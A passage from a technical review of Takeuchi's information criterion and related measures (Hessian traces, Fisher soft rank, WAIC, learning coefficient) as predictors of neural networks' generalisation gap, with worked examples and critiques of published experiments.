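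With 100 examples and best weights (1, 1), the predictors compare as follows:

| Noise variance | Average gap | TIC | d/N | Trace of H | Input slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 0.02 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 2 | 1 |

The gap grows by a factor of 100 from the top row to the bottom, while the parameter count, the Hessian and the input slope stay the same. At the fitted weights, the Hessian and slope would vary slightly with ȳ, but that is random error. The Fisher matrix also stays the same, because the model's own labels always have a variance of 1. Even when the noise variance is 1 and the model is correctly specified, d/N is twice the gap, because the two weights affect the output only through their product.

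This is the simplest case of the argument by Thomas and colleagues that curvature alone cannot predict the generalisation gap. The gap depends both on how much the training set differs from the population and on how much that difference affects the loss, and H contains only the second. They conclude that flatness must sometimes fail as a predictor, not that it is useless for the networks people usually train.

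Sources other than C could also supply the missing information. The training loss is about ½σ² here, so dividing twice the training loss by N would also predict the gap. Another option is to include σ² in the model. Dividing the loss by σ² gives the correct log-likelihood, and in those units the gap is 1/N at every noise level. C is useful when nobody knows the right correction in advance, as is usual with a neural network.

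Murata and colleagues show that C = σ²H holds much more generally, provided that the network has one output, the loss is squared error, the noise is independent of the input, and some setting of the weights represents the noise-free targets exactly. The gap is then σ²/N times the number of directions in which H is not zero. Thomas and colleagues give linear regression as an example.

### Invariance under rescaling

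Rescaling layers changes both H and C, but the changes cancel in TIC. In the notation used for the theorem of Dinh and colleagues, the Hessian at the rescaled weights is DHD, where D is a diagonal matrix containing the scale factors. By the chain rule, every gradient g becomes Dg, so C becomes DCD. If H is invertible,

Tr((DHD)⁻¹DCD) = Tr(D⁻¹H⁻¹D⁻¹DCD) = Tr(D⁻¹H⁻¹CD) = Tr(H⁻¹C).

The last step holds because moving a factor from one end of a product to the other doesn't change the trace, so TIC has the same value for the rescaled network. But the trace of C alone can grow without limit under rescaling, just as the trace of H can.

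The same argument holds for any smooth, invertible change of variables, not only a diagonal D. If the change has derivative matrix J, then H and C at a minimum become JᵀHJ and JᵀCJ, and J cancels as before. TIC therefore doesn't change under the unit-by-unit rescaling that changes the layer measure of Petzka and colleagues, or under the mixing of query and key weights in a transformer. Unlike the Jacobian norm, it is also unaffected by whitening the inputs if the first-layer weights are adjusted to compensate, because that adjustment is a linear change of those weights.

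This proof has a gap for ReLU networks. Rescaling can continuously change the weights without changing the loss, so the Hessian of the data loss has a zero eigenvalue at every minimum with non-zero layers, and H⁻¹ doesn't exist. The pseudo-inverse H⁺ always exists, but (DHD)⁺ is not generally D⁻¹H⁺D⁻¹, so the cancellation can fail. Suppose all four entries of H are 1, as in the two-weight network at (1, 1), but C is the identity matrix. Then rescaling with 0.1 and 10 on the diagonal of D changes Tr(H⁺C) from 0.5 to almost 1.

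Invariance returns if C lies in the range of H, which means that the individual gradients have no component along any direction in which H is zero. The proof takes three steps:

1. Under this condition, C can be written as HMH, where M = H⁺CH⁺. Since H⁺HH⁺ = H⁺, the original criterion Tr(H⁺C) is equal to Tr(HM).
2. Write A for the rescaled Hessian DHD. The rescaled covariance is DCD = DHMHD = A(D⁻¹MD⁻¹)A.
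3. A pseudo-inverse satisfies AA⁺A = A, so Tr(A⁺DCD) = Tr(AA⁺A D⁻¹MD⁻¹) = Tr(A D⁻¹MD⁻¹) = Tr(DHMD⁻¹) = Tr(HM), the same value as before.

Directions that come from rescaling always meet the condition. Moving along them doesn't change the network's outputs or the loss on any example, so every example's gradient is zero in those directions. This is why the pseudo-inverse gave the right answer in the two-weight network with noisy targets. The condition fails when the average loss has no curvature along some direction but the losses on individual examples still slope along it. The gradients then differ between examples in a direction where H doesn't limit how far the weights can move, and the pseudo-inverse leaves that direction out of the estimate.

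## Tests of Takeuchi's criterion on networks

The derivation of TIC assumes a single minimum with curvature in every direction, which deep networks don't have. Only experiments can show whether Tr(H⁻¹C)/N follows their generalisation gap anyway, but few researchers have run any because the matrices are so large. In 2020 Thomas and colleagues ran what was, as far as they knew, the first such test, shrinking the images to make the calculation possible.

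### Exact matrices on small networks

Thomas and colleagues took images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), converted them to greyscale and reduced them to 7 × 7 pixels. At that size, a network with one hidden layer of 70 units has about 4,200 weights, and its Hessian has about 18 million entries. With the original CIFAR-10 images, a network with the same hidden layer would have about 216,000 weights and a Hessian with 47 billion entries.

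They trained five architectures: logistic regression, fully connected networks with one and two hidden layers, and a small convolutional network with and without batch normalisation. They trained each on three datasets with three learning rates, two batch sizes and five training-set sizes from 5,000 to 50,000, for a total of 450 combinations. Naganuma and colleagues later described these as two-layer networks with at most a few hundred weights, which understates the study's scope.

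Since most eigenvalues of H are close to zero, Thomas and colleagues discarded every direction whose eigenvalue was below a thousandth of the largest and inverted H on the rest. The choice of threshold matters because TIC divides gradient variance by curvature. A direction with a gradient variance of 0.001 adds 0.01 to the trace if its curvature is 0.1, but it adds 100 if its curvature is 0.00001, which could easily be an estimation error. Lower thresholds sometimes made the estimates very noisy, and higher ones made them far too low. The predicted gap therefore depends partly on a constant that the researchers chose because it gave reasonable results.

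When H and C were computed on test images, TIC followed the gap closely across all these networks, but the trace of H followed it much less well. The paper shows this in scatter plots rather than with correlation coefficients.

Some of TIC's advantage may come from its division by the number of training examples, N, which varies tenfold in these runs. The gap usually shrinks as N grows, and the trace of the Hessian has no 1/N factor. Akaike's d/N does, but the scatter plots don't include it.

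A second experiment avoided this problem by fixing N at 2,000. Thomas and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer on SVHN, using three random seeds for each setting. In one series they varied the number of hidden units from 8 to 100. In the other they kept 70 units and randomised between 0% and 100% of the labels. TIC matched the gap more closely than AIC or input sensitivity.

AIC's penalty, d/N, rises from 0.25 with 8 hidden units to 3.0 with 100, counting biases. With 70 units it stays at 2.1 however many labels are random. TIC can respond to the labels because a network that has memorised random labels makes confident mistakes on test images, and these mistakes have large gradients.

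### Cheaper versions of the criterion

Calculating Takeuchi's criterion exactly takes too much memory for ordinary networks. Naganuma and colleagues estimate that a ResNet-8, a small image classifier, would need about 200 terabytes. Tests on larger networks therefore use approximations.

One approximation replaces H with the Fisher matrix F, which needs only first derivatives and shares much of its calculation with C. Naganuma and colleagues reduce the computation further by drawing a single label per example from the model's predictions. In the small networks of Thomas and colleagues, using F instead of H barely reduced accuracy.

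The substitution is approximate, because H and F agree within each layer of a ReLU network but not between layers. Papyan (2020), in *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra*, measured the difference in VGG11, which has 28 million weights. H had about ten large eigenvalues, one per class, and a bulk of small ones around zero. Papyan split H into F and a remainder. Removing F eliminated the large eigenvalues, and removing the remainder shrank the bulk considerably. So H and F can differ a good deal in the shallow directions, where TIC is most sensitive to errors in curvature.

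The choice between H and F matters less for coarser approximations. In a ReLU network without normalisation layers, H and F have the same diagonal entries, so any method that uses only the diagonal or the trace gives the same result with either matrix.

The diagonal approximation keeps only the diagonal entries and computes Σ Cᵢᵢ/Fᵢᵢ, so it ignores interactions between weights. In the two-weight network at (1, 1), with a noise variance of 1, every entry of H and C is 1. The exact trace is 1, but the diagonal approximation gives 1 + 1 = 2. Keeping a full block for each layer is more accurate but takes more computation.

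The version that takes the least compute is the trace ratio, Tr(C)/Tr(F), which requires no inverse. For the bowl with curvatures 8 and 2 and a gradient variance of 4 in both directions, the exact trace is 4/8 + 4/2 = 2.5, while the trace ratio is 8/10 = 0.8. With more than one weight and positive entries, the ratio is always smaller than the diagonal approximation, so Naganuma and colleagues call it a lower bound.

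The trace ratio also lacks one of TIC's main advantages, invariance under rescaling. Suppose the first layer of a network contributes 1 to both Tr(F) and Tr(C), while the second contributes 1 to Tr(F) and 3 to Tr(C). The ratio Tr(C)/Tr(F) is 4/2 = 2. Multiplying the first layer's weights by 10 and dividing the second's by 10 changes Tr(F) to 100.01 and Tr(C) to 300.01, so the ratio becomes about 3. The diagonal approximation is invariant because rescaling multiplies Cᵢᵢ and Fᵢᵢ by the same factor.

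The approximations save a lot of time. On one network with at most 720 weights, Naganuma and colleagues needed 105 seconds for the exact calculation with H, 11 seconds with F, 3.7 seconds for the diagonal approximation and 1.9 seconds for the trace ratio. On VGG16, which has about 134 million weights, the diagonal approximation took 13 seconds and the trace ratio took 11.

They measured the loss of accuracy on five kinds of small network trained on TinyMNIST, a version of MNIST with smaller images. Some had skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it, and some were "linear", meaning they had no ReLU or similar function between layers. The table gives τ between each version of TIC and the generalisation gap, using F throughout.

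| Network | Full matrices | One block per layer | Diagonal | Trace ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers | 0.38 | 0.37 | −0.23 | −0.31 |
| Three layers | −0.43 | −0.37 | −0.20 | −0.44 |
| Three layers, skip connections | 0.18 | 0.24 | −0.13 | −0.14 |
| Three layers, linear | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Three layers, linear, skip connections | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The approximations make little difference for the linear networks. For two of the other networks, the diagonal approximation and the trace ratio turn a modest positive correlation into a negative one. In the plain three-layer network, the criterion ranks the models worse than chance even with the full matrices, so the approximations cannot explain the poor ranking.

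Shoham and colleagues found a smaller drop in correlation when they approximated F to compute its soft rank. The soft rank's τ with the gap was 0.84 with the full matrix, 0.78 with KFAC and 0.68 with the diagonal. KFAC approximates each layer's block as the Kronecker product of two much smaller matrices. They also proved that ignoring the links between blocks never lowers the soft rank, so these approximations err on the high side.

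Schneider, Dangel and Hennig (2021) included a diagonal estimate of TIC in *COCKPIT*, a tool for debugging training. The tool computes the estimate from each mini-batch during training, and even with all its instruments switched on, training takes well under twice as long. The estimate is therefore practical to compute, but they didn't test whether it predicts the generalisation gap.

### Over 5,000 networks

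In the largest test of TIC, Naganuma and colleagues trained more than 5,000 networks with 12 architectures, up to VGG16, on TinyMNIST, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The paper appeared in 2026 but is a revision of a 2022 submission, which explains why no transformers were tested.

Naganuma and colleagues expected TIC to work near the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime. In a sufficiently wide network, the weights can move so little during training that the network behaves almost like a model linear in its weights. In NTK theory, training then leads to a unique solution, which is one requirement of TIC's derivation. They used the number of weights per training example, d/N, as a rough sign of how close a network is to this regime. They left out batch normalisation and data augmentation because either can move a network away from it.

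Within each of the 15 combinations of network and dataset, the networks differed only in training settings such as the learning rate and momentum, so the results don't show whether TIC can compare architectures. The table gives τ between the trace ratio, computed on validation data, and the absolute difference between training and test loss.

| Data | Network | d/N | τ, no skip connections | τ, skip connections |
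|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyMNIST | Two layers | 0.09 | −0.31 | |
| TinyMNIST | Three layers | 0.02 | −0.44 | −0.14 |
| TinyMNIST | Three layers, linear | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| MNIST | Six layers | 2.5 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| MNIST | Six layers, linear | 2.5 | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| MNIST | Small convolutional | 269 | 0.55 | |
| CIFAR-10 | Six layers, linear | 8.7 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-8 | 123 | | 0.77 |
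| CIFAR-10 | VGG16 | 3,358 | 0.73 | |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-8 | 123 | | 0.86 |

τ is negative only for small nonlinear networks with far fewer weights than examples, and it is clearly positive for every network with more weights than examples. These are strong results for a formula that takes little compute, but for the larger networks they apply to the trace ratio and the diagonal approximation, since nobody has computed the exact TIC of a network such as VGG16.

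The correlations may also overstate how well Takeuchi's criterion predicts the gap. For ResNet-8, the search allowed learning rates from 0.000001 to 10, so some runs probably learned very little and had almost no gap. Telling these runs apart from fully trained ones is easier than ranking networks that all fit their training data, which is how Jiang and colleagues tested their measures.

The formula can rank gaps well without getting their sizes right. For the plain six-layer network on MNIST, the rank correlation τ was 0.71 but the ordinary correlation coefficient was only 0.43, so the points were far from a straight line.

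### Is it the NTK regime?

The table doesn't establish that TIC works because networks are close to the NTK regime. At a d/N of 0.02, τ ranges from −0.44 to 0.80, depending on whether the network is linear and has skip connections. Above a d/N of 2.5, τ has no obvious trend. VGG16 has nearly 400 times as many weights per example as the linear networks on CIFAR-10, but a lower τ.

Naganuma and colleagues say that d/N is only a proxy for whether a network is in the NTK regime. A network is in this regime if its tangent kernel, which describes how a training step on one example changes the output on another, stays almost constant during training. Whether the kernel stays almost constant depends on the width of the layers, the learning rate and the initial weights as well as on d/N. A network with thousands of weights per example can leave the regime if its learning rate is high enough. Naganuma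 and colleagues didn't measure how much the kernel changed, so some of their networks with a high d/N may not have been in the regime.

A more controlled comparison on TinyMNIST varied d/N, the number of weights per training example. Cutting the training set to 5% of its size raised d/N for the three-layer linear network from 0.02 to 0.36, and τ rose from 0.24 to 0.62. Widening the three-layer network with skip connections raised d/N from 0.02 to 13.9, and τ rose from −0.14 to 0.66. This is better evidence that having more weights per example helps. But 0.36 is still far from the NTK regime by the paper's own measure, and a smaller training set also tends to produce larger gaps, which are easier to rank.

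### A search for training settings

Naganuma and colleagues also tried TIC as a way of choosing training settings. They used successive halving, which starts many runs with different settings, drops the least promising ones at intervals and continues with the rest. The usual criterion for dropping a run is its current validation loss. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-8, this criterion ended up with the third-best settings, while TIC found the best. (They knew the true order because they had also trained every candidate to the end.)

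This was one search on one network, and the difference between first and third place could easily be luck. The version of TIC used here includes the training loss, so it estimates the loss on new data, and the researchers judged the settings by their final validation loss. The search therefore didn't test how well TIC predicts the generalisation gap.

They also report that TIC tracked the gap during training in the settings they considered close to the NTK regime. This could help stop bad runs early. But the result is weaker evidence than a comparison of finished networks, because the gap tends to grow during training and will correlate with anything else that grows steadily.

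### Each trace on its own

Neither curvature nor gradient covariance alone predicted the gap well. In the MNIST and CIFAR experiments, Naganuma and colleagues found no correlation between the gap and Tr(H), Tr(F) or Tr(C) individually, and the pattern differed from network to network. Shoham and colleagues computed F on the training data of small networks and found a τ of 0.28 for its trace and 0.08 for its largest eigenvalue.

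The failure of Tr(C) is expected from the derivation of TIC, because the same gradient variance adds more to the gap in a shallow direction than in a steep one. Jiang and colleagues found gradient variance moderately informative, but their networks had all reached about the same training loss, which removes one large source of variation in the gradients.

Papyan explains the trace ratio's success differently. The networks of Thomas and colleagues had few classes, and so few large eigenvalues, from which Papyan infers that the many small eigenvalues of the bulk dominate both traces. On this reading, the trace ratio predicts the gap from the size of the bulk and does not measure how well the network separates the classes, which the large eigenvalues reflect.

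In support, Papyan analyses logistic regression on artificial data with K classes, where the model always gives the wrong classes a total probability of α. The bulk eigenvalues of F are then

(α/(K − 1)) · (2 − αK/(K − 1)).

With ten classes, this is 0.021 for α = 0.1 and 0.0022 for α = 0.01, so the bulk shrinks almost in proportion to the probability placed on wrong answers.

The argument has weak points. A few large eigenvalues can still outweigh many small ones. For example, ten eigenvalues of 10 add up to 100, while 4,000 eigenvalues of 0.01 add up to only 40. Papyan doesn't report how much the large eigenvalues and the bulk each contribute to the trace in these networks. In the logistic model the large eigenvalues also shrink roughly in proportion to α, so the result doesn't point specifically to the bulk. And if the size of the bulk were enough to predict the gap, Tr(F) alone should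 predict it well, but Naganuma and colleagues found that it didn't. The bulk may well dominate the traces, but if so, its size in C relative to its size in F is more likely to matter than its size alone.

If Papyan is right about the bulk, the trace ratio and the TIC of Thomas and colleagues also depend on different eigenvalues, because the TIC calculation discards eigenvalues below a thousandth of the largest. The two measures could still agree, since C and F were nearly proportional in those networks. When C and F are not nearly proportional, there is no reason to expect one measure to be a good substitute for the other.

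### Later tests

In 2025, Shoham and colleagues tested small networks like those in the 2020 study. They trained three architectures on the same three datasets, with 5,000 to 20,000 examples and several strengths of weight decay. The trace ratio, the version of the criterion that takes the least compute, severely underestimated the gap. They attribute this to a missing factor for the number of directions that matter. Thomas and colleagues had instead found that the ratio overestimated small gaps.

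On test data, Shoham and colleagues got better estimates by multiplying the trace ratio by the soft rank of F than by computing a regularised TIC directly. The product approximates the TIC by assuming that C is proportional to F. It may give better estimates because this assumption smooths out the noise, whereas the full formula still divides noisy gradient variances by small curvatures.

The least favourable results come from a 2026 benchmark by Nakai and colleagues, which grouped TIC with AIC and WAIC, a Bayesian criterion that measures how much the fit varies across plausible weights. They computed all their measures without test images. Several of the information criteria predicted the ordinary generalisation gap on CIFAR-10 poorly, though they predicted the drop in accuracy on altered images better. Reliability also depended on how the networks differed. For one architecture tested on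 corrupted images, the criteria ranked networks fairly well when only weight decay differed, but many measures did no better than chance when only the learning rate did.

Some of this weakness may come from how the benchmark defines the criteria. They include the training loss, and a network with a lower training loss often has a larger gap. The benchmark also measures the gap in accuracy rather than in loss. The weak results are still a reason not to read too much into the high correlations in the earlier studies, which computed their matrices on test or validation data.

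## What Takeuchi's criterion needs and cannot supply

Versions of Takeuchi's information criterion (TIC) tracked the generalisation gap in several groups of networks, but the main tests computed it on test or validation images. Anyone who has labels for such images can measure the gap directly. Naganuma and colleagues say a practical advantage of TIC is that it requires only the trained model, yet they estimated it from validation data in their own experiments.

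### Why training data mislead

Takeuchi's criterion (TIC) is defined by the Hessian of the loss, H, and the covariance of the per-example gradients, C, both taken over the whole population at the weights with the lowest expected loss. These are unknown, so statisticians estimate H and C from the training examples at the fitted weights. This works when there are many examples per weight. But a large network can fit every training target exactly. Under squared error, the gradient on every training example is then zero, so the estimate of C is zero and TIC predicts no gap.

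With cross-entropy, the failure is more gradual. Tr(C)/Tr(F) is roughly the ratio of squared error to uncertainty described earlier. Shoham and colleagues prove that if a network gives every correct training label a probability of at least 1 − ε, with ε below ½, this ratio is at most 2ε on the training data. On new data, the network still makes errors as its uncertainty approaches zero, so the ratio can grow without limit.

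Suppose a classifier chooses between two labels, always with the same confidence. It is right on all its training examples and on 90% of new ones.

| Confidence | Ratio, training data | Ratio, new data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1.0 | 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 9.9 | 0.46 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 99.9 | 0.69 |

The ratio on training data ranks the three classifiers in reverse order of their generalisation gap. The ratio on new data ranks them correctly, although it grows a hundredfold while the gap only triples. The same mistakes raise both the test loss and C on test data, so part of the correlation in the held-out experiments may come from measuring those mistakes twice.

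### Soft rank from training data

Shoham and colleagues respond by splitting the estimate into a part we can compute from training data and a part we can't. If C is about α times F, the gap is about α times the soft rank of F, divided by N. The factor α depends on the network's mistakes on new data, but the soft rank doesn't, because F uses labels drawn from the model's own predictions. For a well-calibrated network, α is close to 1, so we can estimate the gap by dividing the soft rank by N.

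They tested this on the small networks described earlier, training each for 200,000 steps with one of seven strengths of weight decay from 0.01/N to 100,000/N. These are the values of Kendall's τ between the generalisation gap and four measures computed from the training data alone:

| Measure of F | τ |
|---|---|
| Soft rank | 0.84 |
| Log-determinant | 0.82 |
| Trace | 0.28 |
| Largest eigenvalue | 0.08 |

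The log-determinant comes from Bayesian model comparison and sums ½ log(1 + h/λ) over the eigenvalues h, where λ is the weight decay. Like the soft rank, it grows more and more slowly as an eigenvalue increases.

I would not read the whole difference between 0.84 and 0.28 as a victory for this way of counting directions.

Only the two successful measures contain λ. Stronger weight decay lowers the soft rank by definition and usually narrows the gap, so weight decay alone might rank these networks well. The published comparison doesn't include that baseline. The strongest setting amounts to a weight decay between 5 and 20, which presumably leaves networks with tiny weights and almost no gap, and these are easy to tell apart from the rest.

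The soft rank also becomes less accurate with overfitting. Shoham and colleagues ordered their networks by Tr(C)/Tr(F) on the training data and recomputed τ in a moving window covering half of them. The correlation weakened as the ratio approached zero, especially for the soft rank. Extreme confidence could explain this by pushing the eigenvalues of F down towards λ. An eigenvalue of 0.001 adds only 0.09 to the soft rank when λ is 0.01, so the predicted gap would shrink while the actual gap grows.

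The training ratio can at least serve as a warning, since the soft rank is less trustworthy when the ratio is near zero. But many of the networks people want to compare would have a ratio that low. Jiang and colleagues trained theirs to a cross-entropy of about 0.01, which corresponds to a typical probability of 0.99 on the correct label and a ratio of roughly 0.01.

### What the shortcuts leave out

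The trace ratio has a second problem, which better data would not fix. If C = αF and F has k non-zero eigenvalues, then F⁺C multiplies the k corresponding eigenvectors by α and the others by zero, so its trace is kα. But Tr(C)/Tr(F) is α for any k. With α = 1.5, k = 400 and 20,000 training examples, the full formula predicts a gap of 0.03 and the trace ratio predicts 0.000075.

The missing factor doesn't affect the ranking if k is the same for every network. It may therefore have had little effect in the study by Naganuma and colleagues, who compared networks of one architecture at a time. It could matter a great deal in a comparison of narrow and wide networks.

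Rescaling also changes shortcuts other than the trace ratio. For two weights in neighbouring layers, with the rest of the network ignored, let H be diag(1, 1), the diagonal matrix with those entries, and let C be diag(1, 4). Rescaling with D = diag(10, 0.1) changes H to diag(100, 0.01) and C to diag(100, 0.04).

| Version | Before rescaling | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Exact trace, Tr(H⁻¹C) | 5 | 5 |
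| Trace ratio | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| Cut-off at a thousandth of the largest eigenvalue | 5 | 1 |
| Damping of 0.01 | 4.95 | 3.00 |
| Soft rank with λ = 0.01 | 1.98 | 1.50 |

The second direction contributes 4 of the 5 units in the exact trace. After rescaling, its curvature is a ten-thousandth of the largest, so the cut-off that Thomas and colleagues used would discard it. Naganuma and colleagues keep H invertible by damping, which adds a small multiple of the identity matrix before inverting. Damping keeps the direction but halves its contribution.

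The soft rank changes too, but it is easier to defend because weight decay fixes the balance between layers once training reaches a minimum of the penalised loss. Shoham and colleagues point out that their estimate uses the actual weight decay, whereas the earlier one used an arbitrary threshold of 0.001. Nothing in training corresponds to that threshold, so changing the balance between layers can change which directions it keeps.

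### Singular models

The derivation of TIC requires a regular model, even with exact matrices and unlimited test data. A model is regular if different weights always give different predictions and the Fisher matrix is positive definite (all its eigenvalues are positive). Otherwise the model is singular. Neural networks are singular because reordering their hidden units, or rescaling them in ReLU networks, changes the weights without changing the function.

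The pseudo-inverse deals with some of this by ignoring directions in which no example's loss changes. It gave the exact gap in the two-weight network with noisy targets, but it doesn't help where the flat directions change from one point to another. If the best function in that network is zero, a or w must be zero, so the best weights form two lines that cross at the origin. Near the crossing, the loss is proportional to a²w², which no quadratic approximates.

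Naganuma and colleagues accept that networks are singular in general but argue that they are regular in the NTK regime. Their reasons are that training there has a unique solution, the fitted weights are approximately normally distributed, and the Fisher matrix is positive definite.

### Testing the NTK argument

TIC's derivation needs the loss itself to have a single minimum, but the solution gradient descent reaches is unique only for a given starting point. If a model predicts u + v for its single training example, whose target is 1, every pair of weights with u + v = 1 fits exactly. Gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (0.5, 0.5), while a run that starts at (1, 0) stays there. The trained weights in the NTK regime also depend on the initial weights.

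The argument for normality relies on the result that a very wide network's outputs follow a Gaussian process over random initial weights. TIC depends on a different distribution, that of the fitted weights across training sets.

The claim about the Fisher matrix is based on the tangent kernel. Suppose the network has one output per example, and let J be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs on N training examples with respect to the d weights. The kernel is the N × N matrix JJᵀ, and under squared error the Fisher matrix is the d × d matrix JᵀJ/N. Their non-zero eigenvalues are the same apart from the factor N. Naganuma and colleagues conclude that if the kernel is positive definite, the Fisher matrix is too.

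That doesn't follow when d exceeds N. In the example above, J is (1, 1), so the kernel is the positive number 2, but the Fisher matrix has four entries of 1 and eigenvalues 2 and 0. In general, at least d − N of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues are zero. For VGG16, the reported ratio of weights to examples implies 40,000 training images. With ten classes, the Fisher matrix on those images has a rank of at most 360,000, under 0.3% of its 134 million dimensions. Averaging over more images could raise the rank, but the matrix would still be zero along the directions created by rescaling, whatever the images.

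The proof that the kernel is positive definite also assumes a non-polynomial activation function. Linear networks don't satisfy this, although the study counts several of them as close to the NTK regime.

### Too few examples per weight

Suppose, however, that the population satisfied every regularity condition. TIC would still need many examples per weight, as a linear model shows. Let each input consist of d independent standard normal numbers, and let the target be pure noise with variance 1. The best weights are then all zero, the model is correctly specified, and H and C both equal the identity matrix. TIC is d/N. If d is larger than N, gradient descent from zero finds the smallest weights that fit all the examples, and one can calculate the average gap exactly. With 100 examples:

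| Weights | d/N | Average gap | TIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.106 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 2 | 1.005 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.556 | 10 |

With 1,000 weights, the training loss is 0 and the expected loss is ½(1 + 100/899) = 0.556, so the gap is also 0.556. TIC overestimates it by a factor of 18. The derivation fails at its fifth step, which assumes that the training loss has nearly the same curvature as the expected loss. The expected loss curves equally in all 1,000 directions, but the training loss is flat in 900 of them.

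A large d/N is supposed to indicate that a network is close to the NTK regime. This model is exactly linear in its weights, yet the formula becomes less accurate as d/N grows. The experiments do show high correlations, but the proposed theory does not explain them.

In the linear model, quadrupling the noise variance quadruples both the gap and TIC, at any number of weights. This suggests that among networks with the same d and N, TIC can rank gaps correctly because it reflects differences in gradient variance, even when its estimates of their sizes are badly wrong.

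### Functional variance and WAIC

Another reply is to use a criterion that doesn't require a regular model. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, studied one called WAIC. It applies to Bayesian prediction, which averages the predicted probabilities over many plausible sets of weights. These come from the posterior, a distribution that favours weights with a high prior probability and a good fit to the data. The calculation has four steps:

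1. Draw many sets of weights from the posterior.
2. For each training example, compute the variance of log q(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) across the draws.
3. Add up these variances. The total, V, is the functional variance.
4. Add V/N to the training loss of the averaged predictions.

V/N is the estimate of the gap. It is large when plausible sets of weights disagree about the training examples.

In a regular model with many examples, V is the trace in TIC. The posterior is then approximately a bell curve with covariance H⁻¹/N. Under this posterior, the log-probability of example i has variance gᵢᵀH⁻¹gᵢ/N, and summing over the N examples gives Tr(H⁻¹C). When we estimate the centre of a bell curve from 100 numbers, V is about 1 if the numbers have variance 1 and about 4 if they have variance 4. In both cases, dividing V by N gives the gap without computing or inverting a Hessian.

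Watanabe proved that WAIC matches the expected loss of Bayesian prediction on average, up to an error that is small compared with 1/N, for both singular and regular models. It also agrees with leave-one-out cross-validation on individual training sets. The proofs assume that the loss is an analytic function of the weights, an assumption that the kink in ReLU units can violate. For models that are both singular and misspecified, the proofs require a further condition that sometimes fails. They also keep the model fixed as N grows, so they don't cover a network with thousands of weights per example.

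WAIC applies to predictions averaged over the posterior, not to a single trained network. In singular models, the weights that fit best may generalise much worse than those averaged predictions. Sampling from the posterior of a large network also takes a great deal of computation.

### A test with more weights than examples

In *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance*, Okuno and Yano (2021) studied linear regression with more weights than examples and a ridge penalty, which works like weight decay. They proved that the functional variance estimates the gap correctly on average as the number of examples, N, grows. The error shrinks roughly as 1/√N and doesn't depend on the number of weights, provided that the total variance of the inputs and the size of the signal both stay bounded.

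In this setting, N times the gap is exactly a soft rank, with one term for each direction in the data. This result gives the measure used by Shoham and colleagues some support outside the classical regime.

One simulation had 1.5 weights per example, and the curvature fell steadily from one direction to the next. The table gives N times the generalisation gap and the average estimates of that quantity.

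| Examples | True value | TIC with pseudo-inverse | TIC with cut-off | Functional variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 4.4 | 192.5 | 135.6 | 4.3 |
| 400 | 4.4 | 390.1 | 194.1 | 4.3 |
| 800 | 4.5 | 787.6 | 277.7 | 4.4 |

TIC roughly equalled the number of non-zero eigenvalues, and the cut-off only reduced that number. When only ten directions had curvature, TIC was close to the true value of 9.1. This is the most direct check of the NTK argument, since a network in the NTK regime is nearly linear in its weights.

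The comparison is somewhat unfair to Takeuchi's approach because the version of TIC in the table ignored the ridge penalty when inverting the Hessian. Okuno and Yano report that a regularised version that includes the penalty behaves much like the functional variance and is also correct on average for large N. Naganuma and colleagues describe the functional variance method as estimating the same quantity as TIC, but in this experiment that is true only of the regularised version.

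The theorem also defines the gap more narrowly, for weights drawn at random from the posterior and for new data that have fresh labels but the same inputs as the training set. For photographs with reliable labels, fresh labels would be nearly identical to the old ones, so this gap would almost vanish, even though image classification is difficult because the images are new.

For networks, Okuno and Yano approximate the posterior by Langevin sampling, which continues gradient descent from the trained weights with random noise added at every step and requires only first derivatives. They tested it on networks with one hidden layer of 50 to 150 units. The estimates were 31% to 65% of the true gap with 50 training examples, and 73% to 106% with 1,000. More examples also meant fewer weights per example, so the improvement doesn't show that the method works well for very large networks.

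They then used seven real regression datasets with 208 to 949 examples. Adding the estimated gap to the training loss changed its rank correlation with the cross-validated loss from −0.75 to 0.75. The estimate corrected a mostly reversed ranking, but there were only seven datasets, and the target was the loss on new data, not the gap itself.

### The learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, the body of work behind WAIC, also replaces the parameter count, using a quantity called the learning coefficient. As ε shrinks, the volume of weights whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum falls like a power of ε, apart from logarithmic factors, and the learning coefficient is the exponent. In a bowl with d curved directions, the region's width in each direction is proportional to √ε, so the coefficient is d/2. For a single weight with loss w⁴, it is ¼. For the two-weight network at aw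 = 1, it is ½, the same as for a regular model with one weight.

Watanabe proved that the excess loss of Bayesian prediction over the best possible, plus the corresponding excess in cross-validation, approaches twice the learning coefficient divided by N. Each excess therefore averages the coefficient divided by N. In a regular model this is d/(2N), the same rise in expected loss as in Akaike's calculation. The generalisation gap also includes the fall in training loss, and calculating it still requires the functional variance.

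Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, extended the idea to the neighbourhood of a particular trained solution. They also developed an estimator and applied it to image networks and transformer language models. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) reports that such estimates match the known values in deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights.

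Checking the estimates in nonlinear networks is harder because few exact theoretical values are known. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) derives an upper bound for networks with analytic activation functions and notes that general formulas remain largely unknown. Even an accurate estimate of the coefficient would be a measure of complexity, and relating it to the generalisation gap of a single network trained by SGD would require separate evidence.

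### Limits on any estimate from training data

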